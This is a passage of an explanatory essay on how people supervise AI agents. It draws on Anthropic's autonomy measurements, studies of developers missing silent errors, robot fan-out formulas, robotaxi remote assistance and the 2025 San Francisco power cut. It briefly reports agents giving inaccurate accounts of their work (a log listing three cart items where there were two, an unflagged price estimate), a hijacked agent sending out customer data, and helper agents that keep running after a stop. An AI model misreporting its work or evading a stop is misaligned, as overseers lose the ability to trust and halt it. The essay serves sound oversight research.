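The largest body of data on how people supervise agents comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026. It combines records of Claude Code sessions with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' own agents. The session records show work from start to finish, but only for one product, which people use mostly for programming. The tool calls cover many more uses, but the sample shows each action in isolation. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting it themselves.

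A turn in Claude Code lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds, so most turns ended before a person busy with something else would have looked up. Stepping in matters more for the rare long turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

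Experienced users approve fewer actions than new users but interrupt almost twice as often. Among customers' own agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

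Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that users are watching more closely, but they may also mean that more is going wrong. Experienced users probably take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and harder tasks give them more to correct. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have worked differently from the start.

More importantly, nobody counted the errors that users missed, so we can't tell from the interruption rate what share of errors they caught. Suppose two developers each interrupt 9 turns out of 100, always for a good reason. If the agent went wrong in 10 of the first developer's turns and 45 of the second's, the first caught 90% of the problems and the second caught 20%.

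The 0.8% of actions that appeared irreversible, such as emails to customers, still amount to about 8,000 in this sample. An operator can stop these only before the agent acts, so one who waits for something to look wrong will be too late.

### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also stop itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clear up a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%).

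These stops are a form of control, and they suit the timing condition well. The operator doesn't have to detect anything, and if the agent waits for her answer before acting, the window stays open until she replies. But the agent has to ask early enough. Zhu and Cai call asking after an irreversible action "notification rather than control."

The operator also depends on the agent to know when it is unsure. Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent also stops only for errors it suspects, so it would not have stopped over the billing records, and the operator has to find the errors it misses.

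Monitoring software might help with those. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark, AgentMonBench, that tests whether a monitor can find consequential choices the agent made without telling the user, and can point to the evidence. A good monitor would help the operator notice such choices sooner, but she would still have to understand what she was looking at.

### Why watching makes people slower to understand

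The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about automated industrial processes. A designer who automates most of a job leaves the human operator to check that the system is working and to take over when it isn't. Bainbridge notes that taking over requires manual skill and diagnosing the fault requires cognitive skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. But skills deteriorate when people don't use them, and automation removes the routine work that kept operators in practice. An operator who has to handle a rare emergency therefore needs more training than was needed before automation.

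A person also can't move instantly from monitoring a system to controlling it, as Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out. In the shop example, the five minutes for understanding the deletion may be realistic for someone who has worked on the website all day, but not for someone who has been answering emails.

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots and other operators, called this kind of understanding situation awareness and divided it into three levels. A person first perceives the relevant facts, then comprehends what they mean, then projects what will happen next. For the billing records, perceiving meant seeing the log entry, comprehending meant realising that finance still used the database, and projecting meant foreseeing that the agent would delete the backups too.

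In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an automated adviser, which then failed. People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working on the problem to passively taking in information. Supervision by exception involves the same shift, so operators can take longer to understand a problem when they most need to understand it quickly.

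### What experienced developers do

Studies suggest that many people who work with AI agents hardly watch them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run.

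Participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must not take, drafted plans with it and split large tasks into small ones before it ran, then reviewed its code and ran tests afterwards. While the agent was running, most never deliberately looked at its reasoning, and the few who did mostly skimmed it. They relied instead on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was partly because the tasks were small enough to finish quickly.

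This seems to conflict with Anthropic's view that experienced users monitor actively, but a person can interrupt an agent without watching it closely. Some users interrupted Claude because it was slow or stuck, which a person can often tell from how long it has taken.

Some of the developers also found that stepping in didn't work well. One said that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Intervening this way takes more work than pausing the agent and typing a correction, which may discourage people from stepping in early.

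When they reviewed finished work, the developers relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed code and summaries for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent, and one had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Reading someone else's code is slow, and a developer who asks for a fix may have to review everything again, because the agent could have changed other parts. One developer working on a larger system still read and approved every line.

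Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Their interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let errors through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. Agents now take on longer tasks than these developers gave them.

### Looking without seeing

Experiments with planted errors give a better idea of what people miss. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent error that passed the checks in the other two. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

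Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks, but in 23 they only reran an existing example or asked the agent in general terms to check its own work. One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge did not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance would not have returned to zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of those they looked at it and didn't realise what it meant.

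People who caught the silent error took almost twice as long over the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and spent more of the time not typing. An operator who is reading quietly may therefore be overseeing the agent well while producing little activity that a software company can measure. This is another reason to interpret interruption rates carefully.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent error came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task separated the two, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the long-standing research finding that people become complacent around reliable machines.

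Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found similar problems outside programming. They had twelve employees of a large technology company run three tasks at once with an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Only three people noticed, and they still didn't get the right figure. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two.

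### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) update and extend Bainbridge's irony. They argue that overseeing an agent requires critical thinking, knowledge of the task and situation awareness, and that prolonged use of AI weakens all three. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer." On this view, supervising agents will gradually make even a good operator worse at it.

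Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they did not measure it. Developers often train models on human feedback, including what people approve. If tired overseers approve whatever reads fluently, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful oversight even harder.

The evidence for loss of skill comes mostly from other kinds of work. One study they cite, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), followed doctors performing colonoscopies at several centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. In examinations done without the tool, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. The drop is worrying, but the study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed, and the doctors were using the tool as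 an aid while doing the examinations themselves. Another study found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not measure how well anyone supervises an agent. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues support the claim that developers lose touch with code they didn't write, though Passi was an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.

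Dissanayake and colleagues' results support half of the argument. Skill in the underlying task clearly seemed to matter, since beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But people with more experience of AI agents did no better or worse than the rest. If using agents quickly eroded the ability to oversee them, frequent users might have done worse. The study had only 36 participants, so it could easily have missed such an effect, and frequent users may have started out more skilled. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test the same operators repeatedly over months or years and compare them with people who still do the work by hand.

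Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first argument is strong. The second is harder to assess, because agents also make fewer mistakes of some kinds as they improve, which can make operators less attentive even as outcomes get better.

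### Remedies and how well they work

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share the work of keeping overseers alert, and they list six groups of measures.

| Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The overseer records her own view before she sees the agent's; the software asks her what evidence would change her mind |
| Choosing what to review | A person reviews a batch of related actions together; software checks whatever needs no judgement |
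| Measuring the overseer | The employer plants known errors, or tracks whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay high |
| Training | Regular work without AI; practice at recognising one's own flagging attention |
| Scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts for long runs |
| Role design | The overseer knows the work, gains nothing from approving and has no output target |

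Most of these measures come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people overseeing agents. Friction has some of the more direct evidence. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that making people think before accepting an AI system's advice reduced their reliance on wrong advice. People tend to like such systems less, so companies that sell agents have a reason to leave friction out.

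Airport security software has long planted images of fictitious weapons in X-rays of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. Anthropic's experiment tested each of its 1,053 participants once in a similar way, using a dangerous command. Some evidence suggests that people catch more errors after learning what they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants also had more practice by then, and at least one had begun to suspect a trap, so the feedback may not explain the whole increase. Employers would have to plant errors repeatedly, since one visible failure seems to keep people alert only for a short time. Mitchell and colleagues concede that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

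Better displays are the most obvious remedy, but the results so far are mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising a finished run. People recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between displays. Several people who accepted a wrong answer explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

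The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it on another group of twelve. People found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display. The interface helped people notice errors sooner, but they would probably have found those errors anyway. The test was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but it shows why developers should measure missed errors as well as speed and satisfaction.

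### What it takes to stop an agent

An operator who has noticed and understood a problem still has to stop the agent, which can take more than one action. Zhu and Cai say the operator must be able to pause execution, revoke credentials and restore a safe state. Each of these actions has its own difficulties.

A stop button typically ends the main agent's loop, so it requests no further actions. But the agent may already have started helper agents, long-running commands, scheduled jobs or requests on another company's servers, and these can continue without it. To halt everything, the software has to record what each agent started and send the stop signal to all of it. Stopping isn't complete until the last helper stops. If a helper deletes five files a second and receives the signal 30 seconds after the operator presses the button, it deletes 150 more files in that time.

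Revoking the agent's credentials is a useful backup, because a helper left running by mistake can't do much without access. But some systems accept a token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. An agent with enough access may also have created new keys, so the operator has to find and cancel any new keys as well.

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can do damage. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database. It copies the old orders, directs new ones to the new database and deletes the old database. If the operator stops it halfway, some orders may be in one database and some in the other, with neither complete. Programmers can reduce this risk by grouping changes into transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all, and by letting the agent stop only between them. But waiting for a safe stopping point also uses up part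 of the intervention window.

The best order of steps depends on what went wrong. If the agent has made a mistake, the operator can usually pause it, let the current transaction finish or reverse it, and then withdraw the agent's access. If an outsider has hijacked the agent and it is sending out customer data, the operator should cut off its access first and repair the half-finished work later.

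Rolling back means returning a system to an earlier saved state. It works well for coding projects, where version control can reverse one change without affecting the others. Restoring a whole database is cruder. If the last copy dates from 1:00 and the operator stops the agent at 3:00, restoring the copy removes two hours of real orders along with the agent's errors. Some effects need a new action to make up for them, such as a refund for a wrong charge. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a rollback can restore a code repository while a message the agent sent remains public.

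Developers publish much more about watching agents than about repairing the effects of their actions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers, along with technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system records an agent's actions, 6 clearly described where a person or rule can halt an action, and 2 clearly described recovery. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their technical detail, so others probably describe recovery even less often, although companies may have procedures that they don't publish.

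## How many machines one person can supervise: the model and the evidence from robots and vehicles

An operator with one agent can pause it and think. If she has several, an agent that needs intervention may have to wait while she deals with another, and the wait uses up its intervention window. Robotics researchers met this problem more than twenty years ago, when they wanted one person to run several robots, and worked out a simple formula for fan-out, the largest number of machines one person can keep working at once.

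### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich begin with the example of an unattended robot that drives in the direction its user set until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user needs to get it working well again.

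Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the limit by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time:

1. The operator deals with one robot, which can then run alone for NT.
2. Each of the other robots takes IT, so she can deal with NT/IT of them before the first robot needs her again.
3. Counting the first robot as well, she can manage at most NT/IT + 1.

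Suppose each robot runs alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. One operator can supervise at most 10/2 + 1 = 6 robots without leaving any idle. The operator attends to the first robot from minute 0 to minute 2, the second from 2 to 4, and the sixth from 10 to 12. By minute 12 the first robot has run alone for 10 minutes, and the operator returns to it. With a seventh robot, each robot would stand idle for 2 minutes in every round.

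Olsen and Goodrich derive the same formula from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up, IT/(NT + IT). Fan-out is one divided by that share. Here the share is one-sixth, so fan-out is six.

The derivation assumes that the robots are all alike, that no robot's performance depends on another's, and that the operator works without a break. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four robots would keep this operator busy for 8 minutes in every 12, or 67% of the time, and a fifth would take her to 83%. Four is therefore a more sensible number than six, even before anything goes wrong.

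### Adding the time machines spend waiting

In the basic formula, a robot gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell point out that robots often have to wait, for either of two reasons. The operator may be busy with another machine, so a queue forms. Or she may have lost situation awareness, meaning her grasp of what each machine is doing, and not realise that anything needs her. They add the total waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

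fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With one minute of waiting in each cycle, the limit in the example falls from 6 to 10/3 + 1, or about 4.3, so one person can supervise at most four robots. With three minutes of waiting, the limit falls to three.

The correction counts each minute a machine waits as a minute of the operator's work. This is crude for queues, because a machine in a queue is usually waiting while she works on another one, and the formula already counts that interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

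The averages also don't show how unevenly requests arrive. The schedule for six robots works only because each robot needs attention just as the operator finishes with the one before. If run times and interaction times instead vary at random around the same averages of 10 and 2 minutes, the standard queueing model (with exponentially distributed times) gives an average wait of 2.8 minutes for a robot that needs her, even though she is idle 19% of the time. She is idle only when no robot needs her, so she can't use that time to shorten the queue. With four robots, the average wait is still 1.3 minutes.

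That calculation still assumes that the robots need help independently of one another. If one event stops all six at once, the last robot waits 10 minutes, although the average number of requests per hour may hardly change. An operator who plans for the average will have too little capacity during those minutes.

### What fan-out does not measure

Fan-out is the number of machines a person keeps working. To measure it, Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving a user more robots than she can handle, counting at intervals how many are performing above the threshold, and averaging the counts. This procedure doesn't measure whether she notices mistakes.

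They recognize that a robot can look effective when it isn't. For example, a robot moving quickly towards its target may be heading into a dead end and have to back out. In their experiments, users often spotted such problems before the robot did and stepped in early. The clean-up agent that deleted the billing records also looked effective when it wasn't. It worked through the night without needing anyone, so if neglect time is measured by activity, its neglect time was at least as long as the night, and one engineer could have run dozens of agents like it.

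A higher fan-out may not mean the machine is better. Slowing the simple robot down lengthens its neglect time, since it takes longer to reach the next tree. Trusting the robot more also lengthens neglect time if researchers measure it by when users actually step in, and the formula gives the same result whether or not that trust is deserved. Crandall and colleagues add that the operator chooses the threshold. If she accepts lower average performance, she can leave each robot alone for longer and supervise more of them.

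An operator can just as easily shorten interaction time in the wrong way, by reviewing work less carefully. Suppose a coding agent works alone for 30 minutes and its operator needs 15 minutes to review the result properly. The formula gives her a limit of three agents. If she only skims the result for one minute before telling the agent to continue, the limit rises to 31.

Longer neglect times mean less contact with each machine, because fan-out is one divided by the share of the operator's attention each machine gets. The table is for an operator who works eight hours without a break and spends 2 minutes on each visit to a machine.

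| Machine runs alone for | Fan-out | Visits to each machine per day | Time with each machine per day | Longest an error can run before the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 | 40 | 80 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 58 minutes | 30 | 8 | 16 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 238 minutes | 120 | 2 | 4 minutes | 3 hours 58 minutes |

The operator does the same amount of work in every row. In the last row she runs twenty times as many machines as in the first, but she sees each for four minutes a day, and an error can continue for most of a morning. That may be fine if the machines seldom fail and she can reverse what they do, but fan-out doesn't measure either of these conditions.

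Two minutes per visit is also optimistic for 120 machines. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving it instructions. Choosing takes longer as the number of robots grows. Software can choose for the operator, but it may choose badly. For example, a security system that shows a guard the camera that detects the most movement will show waving trees throughout a storm. The operator still has to work out what the chosen robot is doing and why it needs her. Olsen and Goodrich think this step probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are.

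### Four drones and twelve people

Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction in a simulated military mission. Each of 12 participants supervised four drones that flew themselves to targets and had to destroy them within set times. Participants watched the drones' progress, changed plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Nine participants were active-duty officers or in officer training, and nine had some experience as pilots. After at least 90 minutes of training, each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a new plan and one with 13.

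Three participants used each of four displays. The first showed the schedule as a text table, and the second showed it as a coloured timeline. The third also warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes. The fourth used supervision by exception, in which the computer armed and fired by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, but 264 seconds when the participant was doing nothing and hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. Some participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a danger zone. Such lapses accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, where the drones needed more attention.

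Including these waits in the formula cut the predicted capacity for the harder session by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The cut was smallest with supervision by exception, so automation did help, but those participants still overlooked problems. The display with recommendations did surprisingly badly. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones, and then several difficult changes of plan accumulated late in the session.

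With only three people per display, the differences between displays are weak evidence. Every participant had exactly four drones, so Cummings and Mitchell calculated the limits from the waiting times rather than by adding drones until somebody failed. They mention earlier simulations in which operators controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, a range that shows how much the number depends on the task. Still, the gap between 35 and 264 seconds is large, and it matters for design. A better queue would have saved these operators little time, because most of the delay came before they noticed that anything needed their attention.

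### Commanding groups

An operator can also direct a whole group with one command, which Crandall and colleagues describe as managing the team at a higher level of abstraction. In field exercises for its OFFSET programme, the US defence research agency DARPA had one commander direct a large swarm of small aircraft and ground robots. The commander assigned a group a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software worked out what each robot should do.

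When an operator commands robots in groups, the formula gives the number of groups she can manage. If a two-minute command covers ten robots and the group then runs alone for ten minutes, she can manage six groups, or 60 robots. Robots in a swarm can often replace one another, so she may be able to ignore one that breaks down. But she may not know what any single robot is doing, and a mistaken command reaches all ten robots in a group. Grouping suits tasks in which the robots do similar work towards a shared goal, and it would help much less with sixty unrelated jobs.

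### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies supervise large fleets with few people. When a driverless car cannot determine how to proceed, it can request help from someone in a remote centre. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can offer only information or advice, and that a truck acts on the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. Waymo's reply lists tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

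Waymo's staff can't steer or brake, and the car can reject their suggestions. They can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but at the time of the letter nobody had used this tool outside training. According to Tesla's reply, its staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per person. This ratio differs from the true fan-out because some of the cars will have been parked, charging or under repair, and some of the 70 staff belong to a team that handles collisions and other emergencies. A better guide is the number of rides per hour of remote staff time, which is about 34 at Waymo's 400,000 rides a week. The company treats its actual ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential. Herger (2026), in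 *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October, so the ratio of 43, from February, may be out of date.

Waymo can work with so few people partly because they don't watch the cars. Each person answers a question from one car, typically within seconds, then waits for the next question from any car. This pooling shortens queues. If each person had 43 cars of their own, two of those cars might need help at once while a colleague sat idle. The drawback is that whoever answers has to understand the car's situation from scratch.

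Under the basic formula, 43 cars per person would require each car to run alone for at least 42 times as long as an interaction takes, or 21 minutes if an interaction took 30 seconds. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the cars meet this requirement. Waymo did say that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anybody answers. If so, most requests need little human time, but the people in the centre also have no part in most of the decisions.

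A remote assistant's quick answer can keep a car moving and still be wrong. The senator's report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. In a fan-out study, this exchange would count as a success because the car asked for help, received it promptly and drove on.

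### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the slow replies added to congestion.

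SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a harsher account in its summary of a public hearing the following March. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and in at least 63 cases people had to retrieve a car in person. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, so people trying to clear the streets had to compete with the stalled cars for Waymo's attention. Waymo apologised, but at the hearing it would not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it had per car.

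Suppose 1,500 cars each send one question at the same moment, each answer takes 20 seconds, and 70 people are free to reply. Each person has about 21 questions to answer, so the last cars wait about seven minutes. That is a long time to block an intersection, and a car that gets through may need help again at the next dark traffic light. The real number of requests and the staffing that day are not public, but a team that is ample for scattered questions can be far too small when cars across a whole district need help at once.

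Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car's request separately may not be able to work out the right order. Both assumptions behind a simple count failed here, because the cars needed help at the same time and one car's progress depended on another's. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which may have weakened the cars' connection to the staff.

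Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but the software determined how often the cars requested confirmation. Waymo says it introduced these requests as a precaution early in its service. They had worked in smaller outages but became a hazard when a large outage affected a large fleet.

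Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often the cars requested human confirmation. It gave them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In the formula, this lengthens neglect time by removing a human check. That is probably the right choice if people nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, but Waymo has not published figures on how often they did. The company also told the hearing that it had set up a way to deal with urgent problems first.

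Another company, Zoox, limits the number of machines instead. Zoox told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people or makes fewer robotaxis available. Limiting the fleet preserves the human check but reduces the number of rides available. It works best when demand builds up gradually, because withdrawing cars from service doesn't help those already stuck at an intersection. Missy Cummings, the co-author of the drone experiment, told Insurance Journal that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

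### What carries over to software agents

Queues form in the same way for cars and coding agents, and one cause can stop many software agents at once. If twenty agents use the same login service and it fails, all twenty may ask for help within a minute. Zoox's approach is easy to apply to software agents, since an operator can refuse to start another agent while several are waiting for her. The long unnoticed waits in the drone experiment are also a warning, because a software agent that has misunderstood its task may continue with no outward sign of trouble.

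Software agents can also start helper agents during a run, so an operator may think she is supervising six agents when thirty are running. A robotaxi company, by contrast, knows how many cars it has sent out. Richard and colleagues say that this kind of delegation, along with agents that are opaque and change as they work, erodes the operator's understanding of the system and increases the load on her.

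Speed makes the comparison with vehicles less favourable. A car in a city can't travel far in the seconds before a remote assistant replies, and its own software handles braking and avoids collisions in the meantime. A software agent can make hundreds of changes in that time, and there may be no separate system to prevent the harmful ones. However, an agent can usually wait without much loss, for example by holding its deletions for an hour, whereas a car can't delay braking by even a second.

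Variety matters more, in my view. Waymo's remote staff answer a limited set of questions about roads, and must pass a test on each type of request before handling it. Foster describes agents as working in open environments, where nobody has a complete model of the task in advance. One operator's agents might be rewriting a payment system, answering a supplier and analysing a survey, and she has to recall different facts and standards each time she switches between them. Crandall and colleagues' test for a mixed team is whether each machine can run alone long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. One agent whose work takes an hour to understand can make the whole group fail that test, even if the rest need two minutes each. The figure of 43 cars per person is therefore a poor guide to how many varied agents one person can manage.

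Robotaxis and software agents differ most in what happens when nobody answers. Robotaxi companies design their cars to reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means pulling over. The company can then tolerate a slow reply, because a parked car does little harm. Some software agents can also stop safely. A coding agent, for example, can leave a draft unfinished and resume later, but an agent halfway through moving a shop's orders to a new database has no safe point at which to stop.

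The stalled cars in San Francisco also showed that stopping may be safe for one machine but harmful when many do it at once, since hundreds of them can delay an ambulance. Similarly, if twenty agents pause at the same moment while each has exclusive access to some of a shop's records, the shop could be unable to take orders until somebody works out which agent to release first.

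## What happens when people run many AI agents at once

At least until recently, most people who used coding agents ran only one or two at a time. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* counts how many Claude Code sessions each user had active at once over 30 days. At their busiest, 84% of users had one or two sessions running, 11.4% had three, and 4.7% had four or more. Only 6.1% of active time involved more than one agent.

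Many of these people hardly used the product. The median user who never ran two sessions at once was active for 0.7 hours over the 30 days, compared with 32.5 hours for the median user who reached four or more. The 84% figure therefore reflects casual users more than the people who do the most work with agents. But even users who ran several agents had only one active for over 80% of their time. The records fit two explanations. People may be unable to divide their attention, so they use the agents in turn, or the extra agents may be doing small background jobs that need little attention.

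The count covers one product and leaves out helper agents that a session starts, so a user with one session may have ten agents running. Jellyfish Research doesn't say which 30 days it studied, but it mentions products from early 2026, and habits have changed quickly since then.

Newer figures from Anthropic are much higher. About 30,000 agents were active at once in August on its most-used internal platform alone, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of figures the company released in September. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the workforce at more than 3,500, so there were roughly eight agents per employee. This average doesn't show how many agents each person supervises, because other agents may have started many of the 30,000. Anthropic is also far from typical. It sells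 agents, and one employee described "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents that the company's employees had started themselves worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1.

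The six-to-one ratio compares agent hours with employee working hours, so it doesn't show how many agents each person supervises at once. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each employee, included the hours of helper agents, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. At six to one, each employee has 240 agent hours a week. That would average six agents running at a time if all those hours fell within working hours, or about 1.4 if they were spread over all 168 hours of the week. A single session with five helpers would also produce a six-to-one ratio while it ran, although the employee would be talking to only one agent.

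The ratio shows that agents now do much more than their operators could follow in real time. An employee who spent her entire week watching agents one at a time would see a sixth of their work.

### Agents that wait

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

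The 80% figure may overstate how long people keep agents waiting during the day. Suppose an employee runs four sessions in office hours, and in each the agent works for 30 minutes and waits for 10, so waiting makes up 25% of the total time. She starts a fifth session at 5:00 pm. The agent finishes its first piece of work at 5:30 and waits until she returns at 9:00 the next morning. Waiting now makes up 87% of the total, though she was just as attentive during the day. If the 80% includes nights and weekends, some of it is time when people were off work.

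When an agent waits for an answer, its output is delayed, but the operator can still intervene. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If a company assumes that it does, the easiest way to keep them busy is to let them continue without an answer, which removes the points at which a person could have redirected them.

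Waiting becomes a control problem when something urgent is in the queue. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who raise the same alarm whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding. Hochstein connects this to an older finding from research on people and automation, that a machine needs some model of what a person is doing and intends to do to judge when to interrupt.

With one agent this hardly matters, because the operator just reads its request. With ten, she may have to open all ten requests to find the urgent one. If each takes her three minutes to understand and the urgent one is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, she spends an average of 13.5 minutes on other requests before reaching it, and 27 minutes in the worst case. Software could sort the queue by how much harm a delay or a wrong answer would do. But if each agent rates its own requests, its mistakes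 about what matters carry over into the ranking. The clean-up agent mistook the billing records for junk, so it would have ranked them last.

### More output than anyone can read

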